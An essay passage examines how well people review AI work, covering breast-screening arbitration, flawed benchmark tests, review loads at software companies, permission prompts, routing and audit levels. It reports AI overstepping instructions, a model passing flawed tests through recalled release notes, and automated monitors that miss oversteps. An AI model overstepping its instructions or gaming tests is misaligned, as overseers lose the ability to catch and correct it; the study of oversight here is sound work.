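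The Sydney researchers did find one situation where double-checking went with fewer errors. The hospital let nurses decide whether to have 1,577 lower-risk doses double-checked, and they asked a colleague to check 416 of them. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 37 without one, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as experience and interruptions. Nearly all of these checks were primed too, so independence can't explain the result. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, which suggests that many of those who asked were unsure about something. A colleague who knows what the doubt is has a specific question to answer, unlike one who must confirm every dose on the ward.

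## Whether a panel can judge work that none of its members could check alone

Any trained nurse can check a dose, so a second nurse adds another chance to catch an error that the first could have caught herself. Boards that review AI's work may face a harder task, because an AI system can produce a mathematical proof, a large program or a research paper that no member could have produced and that perhaps none could check from beginning to end. Whether several such people can check the work better together depends on what makes it hard to check.

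### Four ways for work to be hard to check

Some answers, like the factors of 8,051, are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a rota that gives 40 surgeons their operating days without double-booking any room. Nobody on the hospital's board could draw up such a rota, but the members can divide the week between them and look for clashes. If one member finds two surgeons booked into the same room, the others can see at once that she is right, so she doesn't need to win a vote. One person with enough patience could do the same checking, so the panel mainly adds speed and more chances to notice a clash. Some mathematicians now ask for AI's work in a form that is similarly easy to check. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, accept an AI system's solution to an unsolved problem only if it is a proof that a computer can check.

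Other work has parts that different people can check. Suppose an AI system designs a trial of a new drug, and the board consists of a pharmacologist, a statistician and a lawyer. Each catches 80% of the errors in her own third of the plan and 10% of the errors elsewhere, so on average each would catch 33% alone. If each checks her own part, the board catches 80%, so it has added competence that no member had alone.

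A panel can also waste that competence. If the three members read the whole plan and reject only what a majority considers wrong, they will catch about 15% of the errors, fewer than any of them would alone, because the two who don't understand a problem outvote the one who does. If one objection is enough, they will catch 84%, but with more false alarms, because each member also judges parts she doesn't understand. A board of specialists should therefore divide the work and let each member's objection stand until somebody answers it. Even then, the board can miss inconsistencies between the parts. For example, the pharmacologist may exclude patients with kidney disease while the statistician approves a calculation that includes them.

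A panel helps less when every member would overlook the same flaw. Suppose the system calculated children's doses from weights that a clinic had recorded in pounds, and everyone on the board assumed the weights were in kilograms. They would all understand the mistake if somebody pointed it out, but their errors are perfectly correlated, so neither adding members nor changing the voting rule will help.

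Finally, a panel may face work that none of its members can judge, even when someone points to the crucial spot. Suppose an AI system marks a faint patch on a mammogram as cancer, but the patch looks normal to every radiologist on the panel. If each radiologist is as likely to reject a correct finding as an incorrect one, the panel will be too, whatever voting rule it uses.

Majority voting makes a panel less accurate than a single member if the members judge findings by how plausible they look and the true ones look odd, as with Condorcet's voters who are usually wrong. If three independent members each reject 60% of correct but surprising findings and 20% of plausible errors, a majority will reject 65% of the correct findings and only 10% of the errors. The panel could still do well by using other evidence, such as the system's record on earlier cases, but one person could use that too.

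### An AI system as second reader in breast screening

A British study of breast screening includes many cases of this last kind, because doctors didn't find half of the cancers until months or years after the mammogram. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took the records of 50,000 women already screened at two London centres. They excluded about 9%, nearly all because the AI system couldn't process their images. Of the remaining 45,602 women, 723 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months of the mammogram.

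Two people had originally read each mammogram. Warren and colleagues used both readings in the study's human arm, and in the AI arm they replaced the second with a reading by a system Google built. Pairs of readers then arbitrated, making a further decision on whether to recall the woman for tests. One centre arbitrated only when the two readings disagreed, and the other did so whenever either reading favoured a recall. Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers arbitrated 8,732 cases. The women had received their results years earlier, so these decisions didn't affect their care.

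| | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women with cancer recalled (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Cancers found at that screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Cancers found before the next screening (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
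| Healthy women correctly cleared | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

In the "before" columns, a case counts as recalled if either reader recalled it. The human arm's figure is 100% by definition, because the original screening could find a cancer only if at least one reader had flagged it.

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 70 more women with cancer than the human arm. After arbitration, its lead was about nine, a difference that could be due to chance. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that replacing one of the two readers with the AI raised the cancer detection rate by 18–20%, but it measured this before any arbitration.

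The final result is still useful to a health service short of radiologists. The AI arm met the study's target of being no more than five percentage points worse than the human arm on either measure of accuracy. It needed 46% fewer initial readings, counting the women whose images would still need two human readers, but 53% more arbitrations. It also lost nearly all of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early.

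Most of that loss came from 93 women with cancer whom the AI had recalled and the arbitrating readers cleared. Warren and colleagues set these against 2,307 healthy women for whom the readers were right to overrule the AI. It is more revealing to divide the 93 according to when doctors found the cancer. (The totals for women with cancer in this table follow from the percentages that the study reports, so they are approximate.)

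| Women whom the AI wanted to recall | Number | Overruled | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |
| Cancer found at that screening | about 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Cancer found later | about 105 | 80 | 76% |

The readers overruled 74% of the AI's recalls of healthy women, but only 4% of its recalls of women whose cancers the original screening had found. For women whose cancers emerged later, they overruled the AI about as often as they did for healthy women, so they would have done about as well on those cancers by rejecting three-quarters of the AI's recalls at random.

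Some of this contrast comes from how the groups are defined. The cancers found later are those the original readers and arbitrators had missed or dismissed, so we would expect similar readers to find them hard to identify. The result still matters because these are the cancers a health service hopes to find by adding AI. The arbitrating readers agreed with the AI mainly on cancers that earlier readers had found without it.

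### What the readers could see

The readers had some good reasons to refuse. They first looked at the current mammogram and any from the previous round of screening. They then saw the first reader's notes and the AI's copy of the images, with boxes around the areas it had marked as suspicious. The boxes didn't show the AI's level of confidence, what kind of abnormality it had found or why it had marked that area.

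Radiologists who didn't take part in the study had recorded where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women. For 36 of them, the AI had marked only the wrong place. A reader who saw healthy tissue inside the AI's box was right, and the AI's recall counted as correct only because the woman turned out to have cancer somewhere else. Some of these recalls may have been coincidences. The AI flagged 7% of healthy women, and at that rate it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with later cancers even if it couldn't detect any of their cancers.

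For another 20 women, the AI had marked the cancer but also at least one place where there was none. Four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one and missed another. The 93 women averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 among women with cancer in general. A reader who has just dismissed two marks on harmless spots will probably look at the third with less patience.

That leaves 24 women for whom the AI had marked the right place and nothing else. These cases matter most for panels, because both readers knew exactly where to look and still decided that the woman didn't need further tests. Showing them the right place wasn't enough, whereas pointing to the column would have been enough in the example of the weights in pounds.

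Earlier mammograms may account for some of these refusals. A spot that hasn't changed in three years is less likely to be cancer, and the readers knew that the AI didn't use earlier images. They had earlier images for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the women they arbitrated in the AI arm. They reported that these images changed their decision in about two-thirds of the cases where they were available (66% in the paper's results, 71% in its discussion). So the readers were often using real evidence that the AI lacked, but for these women it misled them.

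The readers were also new to the system. Only one of the 22 had used AI for this work before, although all had studied 100 practice cases with the AI's decisions and the correct answers. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Experience might help readers recognise when to believe the AI, but only if they find out what happened to the women they cleared, which can take three years in ordinary screening.

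A panel could instead be more willing to recall. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes two or three senior readers reconsidering women whom only the AI had flagged for recall, with instructions to recall those with subtle changes as well as those with clearly suspicious ones. This would probably have helped some of the 24 women, but being readier to recall doesn't necessarily make readers better at telling who has cancer. If the London readers had accepted half of the AI's recalls instead of a quarter, and had still been unable to tell later cancers from false alarms, they would have recalled about 28 more women with later cancers and about 750 more healthy women. That is 27 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer, compared with about 12 for the second reader in Norway.

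### Answer keys that experts had approved

In the London study, the correct answers emerged with time, because a cancer eventually shows itself. Software can mark computer programs and mathematical answers as right or wrong in seconds, but it does this by checking them against a set of tests or an answer key, and people have to decide whether those are correct. Two widely used benchmarks (standard sets of problems for measuring AI systems) show that even expert reviewers can get this badly wrong.

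SWE-bench measures whether AI can fix faults in real software. Each problem gives the AI a description of a fault and the code that contains it. Hidden tests, taken from the programmers' original repair, then check whether the AI's fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts how the company tried to remove flawed problems from the benchmark in 2024. Some tests rejected correct fixes and some descriptions were too vague, so OpenAI had three expert software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500, which it published as SWE-bench Verified.

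By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI began to wonder whether the remaining failures were due to flaws in the problems rather than the AI's limitations. It selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaws they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

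In 49 of these, the tests accepted only fixes written in a particular way. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In 26 others, the tests also checked for work that wasn't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

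The auditors looked only at problems that an AI had trouble with, so we can't conclude that 59% of the whole benchmark is flawed. If all the other problems were sound, the figure would be 16%. But this selection also hides the opposite flaw, tests that accept broken fixes, because the AI appears to succeed on those problems. OpenAI also had an interest in attributing its model's failures to the benchmark, although anyone can check the examples it published.

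A whole panel can overlook flaws like these, yet easily understand them once they are pointed out. Any engineer can see the problem with `get_annotation` once she compares the test with the description. But a reviewer who has just read the original repair already knows the name, and may not notice that the description leaves it out. She would have noticed if she had tried to write a fix from the description alone, though that takes much longer than reading one. In 2026, the engineers knew which problems to suspect because o3 had repeatedly failed them. Each problem also had twice as many engineers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra people and how much from knowing where to look.

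The flawed tests also made some passing results misleading. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had passed 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Someone who saw only the score would have mistaken this for programming skill.

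FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, had even more errors. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that more than 60 mathematicians contributed to the benchmark and that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch then commissioned second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch still believed that errors were uncommon. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and adopts 10% as a conservative estimate.

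AI again pointed people to possible errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch said it believed most of these flags were valid. People then reviewed the problems thoroughly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

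If the problems in the 2024 sample contained errors as often as those in the later benchmark, the second reviewers found only about one in eight of the errors. The true share may have been higher, because the benchmark changed in the meantime and the 2026 review may have counted smaller errors. Even so, these specialists greatly underestimated the error rate in other specialists' work.

The difficulty of the problems probably explains much of this. Solving a typical one takes a researcher hours, and some take days. A reviewer who follows the author's solution may accept the same unjustified step that the author did. Solving the problem from scratch makes a reviewer much more likely to get a different answer and discover that something is wrong, but few people can do this.

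Bringing more mathematicians together helps to solve such problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition on a small part of the benchmark, in which the average team solved 19% of the problems and the teams together solved 35%. But the organisers could combine the teams' results this way only because they had an answer key. A panel without one would have conflicting answers to many problems and would have to work out which were right.

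### Researchers judging work on their own questions

Reviewers judge work better when they have already done the same work themselves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked the people who wrote two unpublished papers to judge AI-written papers on the same questions. One question was whether changing a language model's weights can adjust its personality traits separately. The other was how to detect that a model for analysing tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

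For each question, an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of computing credit for the model and additional computing power for experiments. It could search the web, but the human researchers' results weren't available there. The agents completed all the engineering and produced full papers. The human researchers then reviewed these papers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personality traits a 2 and the other a 1. Both scores were clear rejections, and the reviewers were confident in them.

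This result is much better than those for the benchmarks. The papers contained real experiments and long lists of limitations, but these did not mislead the reviewers. Their reviews suggest that knowing the answers contributed less to their success than one might assume.

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on changing data, objected mainly to its logic. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy, an objection any careful reader could make. He also recognised that the method the agent recommended already existed, for which he needed knowledge of the field but not his own unpublished results. He used his private experience only to confirm that the signals the agent had tried don't work, and he rejected the paper even though he knew this part was true.

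David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, complained that the agent had hand-picked its five personality traits and measured them in a way that might be circular, because it counted words typical of a trait after training the model on text full of such words. He also said the paper "basically misses the point of our paper". That comment does depend on private knowledge, but he added that he would leave it out of a real review.

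In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, another AI system reviewed each paper with access only to the finished document and the conference's review form. It had none of the authors' private knowledge, yet it raised many of the same objections. It noticed that the traits were hand-picked, questioned the measure based on word counts, and pointed out that six failed signals don't prove that none could work.

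The human reviewers were better at judging which objections mattered. The AI reviews listed the fatal problems among many minor ones and mostly gave a "weak reject", a milder verdict than the authors gave. One of the outside AI reviewing tools that the agents consulted recommended accepting early drafts. Months of work on a question probably help a researcher tell a fatal flaw, such as hand-picked data, from a minor one, such as an awkward paragraph. But an experienced researcher in the same field might have been able to do this too, and Kirgis and colleagues didn't ask any who were unaware of the original results to review the papers.

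We also can't estimate the reviewers' false-alarm rate from this study, because both papers were poor and someone who rejected every AI-written paper would have reached the same verdicts. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and also that some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A fairer test would mix strong and weak papers, hide who wrote them, and compare the original authors with other experts.

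Review by ordinary conference reviewers would be a demanding test of the AI papers, but not a reliable one. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. The reviewers worked in the field, but few had worked on the exact question addressed by the paper they were reviewing.

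Nguyen and Africa had already worked on the question themselves, and each drafted his review without a panel. An organisation could copy this by having someone work on a question independently before seeing the AI's answer. For a difficult research question, this work takes months and is most of what the organisation wanted the AI to do.

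## Whether review keeps up with the volume of AI output

Nguyen and Africa each had one AI-written paper to judge. Most reviewers of AI work have a queue of outputs, and AI can add to it much faster than an organisation can hire and train reviewers. A procedure that works for ten outputs a week may fail for a hundred, even if the outputs are no harder to check.

### How volume weakens review

A higher volume of AI output most obviously affects reviewers' time. A reviewer with six hours a week can give 12 outputs half an hour each. If AI doubles the number of outputs, she has to spend half as long on each, work longer or approve some unread.

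Error rates also tend to fall as volume grows, because organisations use AI more when it gets better. If a better system makes 50 errors in 10,000 outputs instead of 50 in 1,000, and the reviewers in the running example keep their usual catch and false-alarm rates, they will still catch 22 errors but raise 995 false alarms instead of 95.

They probably won't keep those rates, because people who seldom find an error stop expecting one, the reverse of what happened to the Stockholm radiologists. Checking everything thoroughly can also be expensive. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University's business school gives the example of loan documents that an AI agent prepares in three minutes and a person needs 11 hours to verify. A bank that wanted to show savings would be tempted not to report those hours.

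The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft gradually lose the skills they need to step in. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. By then the operators are out of practice, and they know less about the current state of the process because they haven't been running it. Bainbridge thought that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

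Reviewers of AI-written software are in a similar position. Most of them learned to recognise bad code by writing code, which AI now does for them. To test how this affects learning, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers a task that involved learning a new programming library (a collection of ready-made code) and randomly chose who could use AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it (about three-quarters of a standard deviation) and did not finish the task significantly faster. Developers who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

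According to the passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote from the study, the skills that suffered were understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, all of which a reviewer needs. But the experiment was small and covered people learning something new, so we can't infer from it how quickly an experienced reviewer would lose her skills. It is stronger evidence that an organisation could have trouble replacing her.

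### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the author merges them into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

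| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

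Each active developer produced 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. If developers had kept their reviewing hours fixed, the time available for each pull request would have fallen to 48% of what it was. The pull requests had also grown. Each developer changed about 2.4 times as many lines per month, so the time per line would have fallen to 42%.

The actual load on reviewers was close to this. The whole company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to review.

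The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, but approved about twice as many without comment. Detailed review per person hardly changed, so it covered a much smaller share of the work. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Since the total had tripled, about nine times as many went without human review.

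An approval without comment may follow a careful reading, and automated reviewers may have raised points that people used to raise. Review became lighter across the company's work as a whole, but reviewers don't seem to have checked AI-written code less carefully than other code. Compared with other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

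### Whether quality held

The company's basic measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85% by the end, and the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly.

One explanation is that code quality did not fall. If reviewers had let through a lot of badly broken code, someone would have had to undo it, often within days. He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to repair their AI-written pull requests. In the week after merging one, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general rather than specifically with repairs.

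But somebody has to notice a defect before anyone can revert it, and fewer people were reading the code. AI use rose most steeply after November 2025 and the data ended in April 2026, so most of the AI-written code had probably been in use for less than six months. Security flaws and hard-to-maintain designs can take much longer to cause trouble. Developers may also repair a defect with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8 times, though they can't tell whether these fixes repaired new defects or old ones. They had no records of incidents or customer-reported defects.

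Human review may also have prevented few reverts, so doing less of it would hardly change the rate. But some evidence suggests that review does matter. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of three open-source projects by McIntosh and colleagues, in which participation in code review predicted the number of defects that emerged after release, which the company's data don't include.

He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out harm that appears more slowly, which seems right. Even if the failure rate stays constant, a company with three times as many changes will have three times as many failures to find and repair. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new code repositories, so others may do worse.

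### Review comments in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for a similar trend in public AI projects. They collected pull requests from 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers, and compared the first quarter of 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted the comments human reviewers left on specific lines of code.

The paper separates pull requests with traces of AI use, such as a label added by a coding tool, from those without. It also treats 42 "fleet" accounts as a separate group, each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The bottom two rows of the table follow from the paper's monthly totals.

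| | Early 2024, excluding fleet accounts | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, traces of AI | June 2026, fleet accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a human review | 77% | 79% | 71% | 20% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 0.80 |
| Average lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 | 732 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.59 |

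Comments per line fell by more than half, even in pull requests with no trace of AI, mostly because pull requests got larger. Their average size grew by about 65%, while the number of comments on each fell by about a quarter. Pull requests with and without traces of AI received the same number of comments each, so their comments per line differ only because their sizes differ.

Whether that means reviewers paid less attention depends on what the extra lines contained. The count included generated files and copied code, which reviewers can reasonably skip. But if the extra lines were ordinary code, reviewers were commenting less while checking more of it.

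The low figures for fleet accounts call for caution because Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by volume alone and did not examine whether they used AI. Fleet accounts already had less review in early 2024, when people reviewed about half of their pull requests. The later fall to 20% came largely from projects new to the sample. In projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of fleet accounts' pull requests in June 2026. However, fleet accounts' share of merged pull requests did rise, from about 5% to 15%.

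The number of comments is an imperfect measure of attention. A careful reviewer may find nothing wrong and leave no comment, and someone who only skims the code may still comment on its spacing. People may also discuss the code in a meeting or a chat. Bodkin and colleagues treat a fall in comments as a reason to investigate whether people understand the work, not as proof that they don't. They also warn that steady numbers don't prove good understanding.

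Other samples of open-source software show less review of AI's work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of pull requests written by AI agents in popular repositories had no recorded review, and that AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments that did exist. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Some maintainers probably read the code without leaving a record, as the first study points out.

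### What AI companies say about their own reviewing

Companies that build AI have the same problem. Anthropic, whose Claude models wrote more than 80% of its merged code by May 2026, has predicted that if its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Bodkin and colleagues quote this along with an Anthropic employee who said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon wrote that staff now have to ask one AI system to read another's output, whereas people still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

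These remarks come from individuals, and we can't tell how typical they are, so the companies' descriptions of their procedures are more informative. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, divides the adoption of AI into several steps and places Anthropic on the third. At that step, automated reviews check the code and people intervene only for exceptions. At the next, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, most of them started by other agents. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" a quarter of its research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task while a person supervises, corrects and approves it. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person could supervise, correct and approve the work without understanding it.

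### Asking permission for every action

The best measurements from an AI company concern a smaller kind of sign-off. Claude Code can prompt its user for permission before it runs a command, such as one that deletes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

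Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless. To find out whether users would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when testers had seen 50 or more requests before it.

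We would expect this decline if frequent requests wear people down, though testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. The testers were also working on somebody else's code, where they had little to lose. And Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its product, in which an automated check, rather than the user, now approves or blocks most actions.

That automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Of the 116 that it allowed, testers had refused only six. Adding human approval to the automated check, with either able to block a command, would therefore have stopped 89.6%, about half a percentage point more. If the testers' misses had been independent of the automated check's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused safe commands, so we can't compare the two on false alarms.

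Many users had already stopped answering the requests one by one. By June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules approving certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. But when Claude presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections must reflect taste or a change of mind rather than errors. Still, plans come up less often than commands, and users can compare a plan with what they wanted.

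### Sending only the risky outputs to people

People may not need to review every output equally closely. A spelling correction on a help page can be published without review, while a change to the payment system needs an expert's review. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. This is called risk-based routing, and the rule or program that decides which outputs people review is called a router.

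Let $s$ be the share of wrong outputs that the router sends to people, and $c$ the share of those that people catch. The catch rate of the whole procedure is then

$$s \times c$$

Suppose the volume in the running example rises from 1,000 outputs to 3,100, of which 155 are wrong, but the reviewers still have time to read only 1,000 properly. At their normal pace, they catch 44% of the errors in the outputs they read. If they rush through all 3,100, assume they catch only 20%.

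| What reviewers do | Wrong outputs they read | Errors caught (of 155) |
|---|---|---|
| Rush through all 3,100 | 155 | 31 |
| Read 1,000 chosen at random | 50 | 22 |
| Read 1,000 from a router that sends them 80% of the errors | 124 | 55 |
| Read 1,000 from a router that sends them every error | 155 | 68 |

Reading a random third of outputs carefully catches fewer errors than reading all of them hastily. Using a router to choose which outputs people read carefully is better than hasty reading only if it sends them at least 45% of the wrong outputs, so the case for routing depends on whether routers can detect errors before review. A good router also makes reviewers less likely to stop expecting errors, because they see more of them, but nobody checks the outputs the router holds back.

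In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested two obvious ways of routing. She had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from British MPs to the prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its answers with human coders' topics. She ran the model in eight configurations that differed, for example, in whether the instructions included examples. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%.

Under one rule, a question went to a person if the model's confidence score was below 0.99. Depending on the configuration, this flagged between 0.9% of the questions (about 11) and 41% (about 490). The score came from the probability the model gave to a topic at one point in its output, and in some configurations that point could come before its final answer. A public body that chose a threshold without testing it could therefore send its reviewers almost no questions, and the low number of referrals would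 look like a sign of quality.

The other rule was to trust an answer if all eight configurations agreed on it. They agreed on about 76% of the questions, but for 191 of these the shared answer differed from the human coders' answer. If a public body used Yorke's standard configuration and sent people only the disputed questions, the reviewers would see 24% of the questions and about 48% of the errors. That is twice as many errors as they would see in a random selection of the same size, but slightly more than half of the errors would still go unreviewed. The eight configurations share a model and tend to make the same mistakes, much as the lung-scan trainees did after the same lecture.

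Yorke did not study what reviewers would do with the questions they received. She also read 37 British and EU policy documents on checking AI and found no consistent expectation that organisations report how they decide which outputs people review.

Anthropic's automated check includes a much better router, a fast filter that errs on the side of caution. In the company's tests, this filter flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and about 93% of a small sample of 52 actions in which Claude had really overstepped its instructions. A second, slower AI check then reviews the flagged actions. This reduces false alarms to 0.4% of ordinary actions, but the two stages together miss 17% of the 52 oversteps. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

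People could do the second stage instead, and they might know better what they had agreed to. But if they caught only 13.6% of the dangerous actions they saw, as the testers did, the whole procedure would catch about 13%. If they caught 17%, as testers did early in a session, it would still catch only about 16%. The company recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes, which assumes that people will read a few important requests much more closely than the testers read theirs.

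A router's errors are also harder to discover than a reviewer's. If the router wrongly withholds an output from review, no reviewer sees it, and the records show only a smaller queue. The organisation can estimate $s$ only by checking some of the outputs the router let through without review.

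## What audit panels find, and what they need in order to find it

An organisation that checks some of the outputs its router let through is already doing a small audit. Auditors examine far fewer outputs than everyday reviewers, so they catch few individual errors, but they can spend longer on each output and ask how it was produced. A reviewer of a software change usually sees only the change, while an auditor can also ask for the failed tests, earlier versions and approval record, and interview the people involved. If a company refuses these requests without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial audit standards already allow.

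### How much a sample can show

Suppose a share $f$ of outputs is faulty and auditors examine $n$ of them, chosen at random. Each has a probability of $1-f$ of being sound, so the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty output is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to plan their audits of AI research. If 5% of the work would fail an audit, 14 audits give roughly an even chance of finding at least one failure, 45 give a 90% chance, and 90 give a 99% chance. If 25% would fail, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance.

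These numbers hold only if auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognise only half, $f$ in the formula falls from 5% to 2.5%, and they need 182 audits instead of 90 for the same 99% chance. If they can't recognise a certain kind of failure at all, no number of audits will reveal it.

False alarms matter even more. In the running example, 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and reviewers catch 44% of wrong outputs and flag 10% of correct ones. If auditors no better than these reviewers sampled 90 outputs, they would see four or five wrong ones and flag about two of them, along with eight or nine correct ones. They would flag about nine even if all 1,000 outputs were correct. Even auditors who wrongly fail only 1% of sound work would have a 60% chance of doing so at least once in 90 audits. If an audit can halt a project, its auditors must therefore spend long enough on each case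 to be nearly always right.

In such a sample, even perfect auditors would find only four or five of the 50 errors. The main benefit is that the organisation learns that about 5% of the outputs are wrong, and therefore that its ordinary review is letting errors through. It also gets a few examples from which to work out why.

### Four levels of access

What auditors can find depends partly on what a company shows them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence outsiders can have in an audit's conclusions.

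| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
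| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the systems' internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Careless safety practices; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; undisclosed training of models; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
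| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, checks on computer hardware, surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all companies working close to the frontier of AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-1 was the best that existed when the paper appeared in January 2026, and the two highest levels were not yet feasible. The paper estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year above that, though it calls these estimates very uncertain. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

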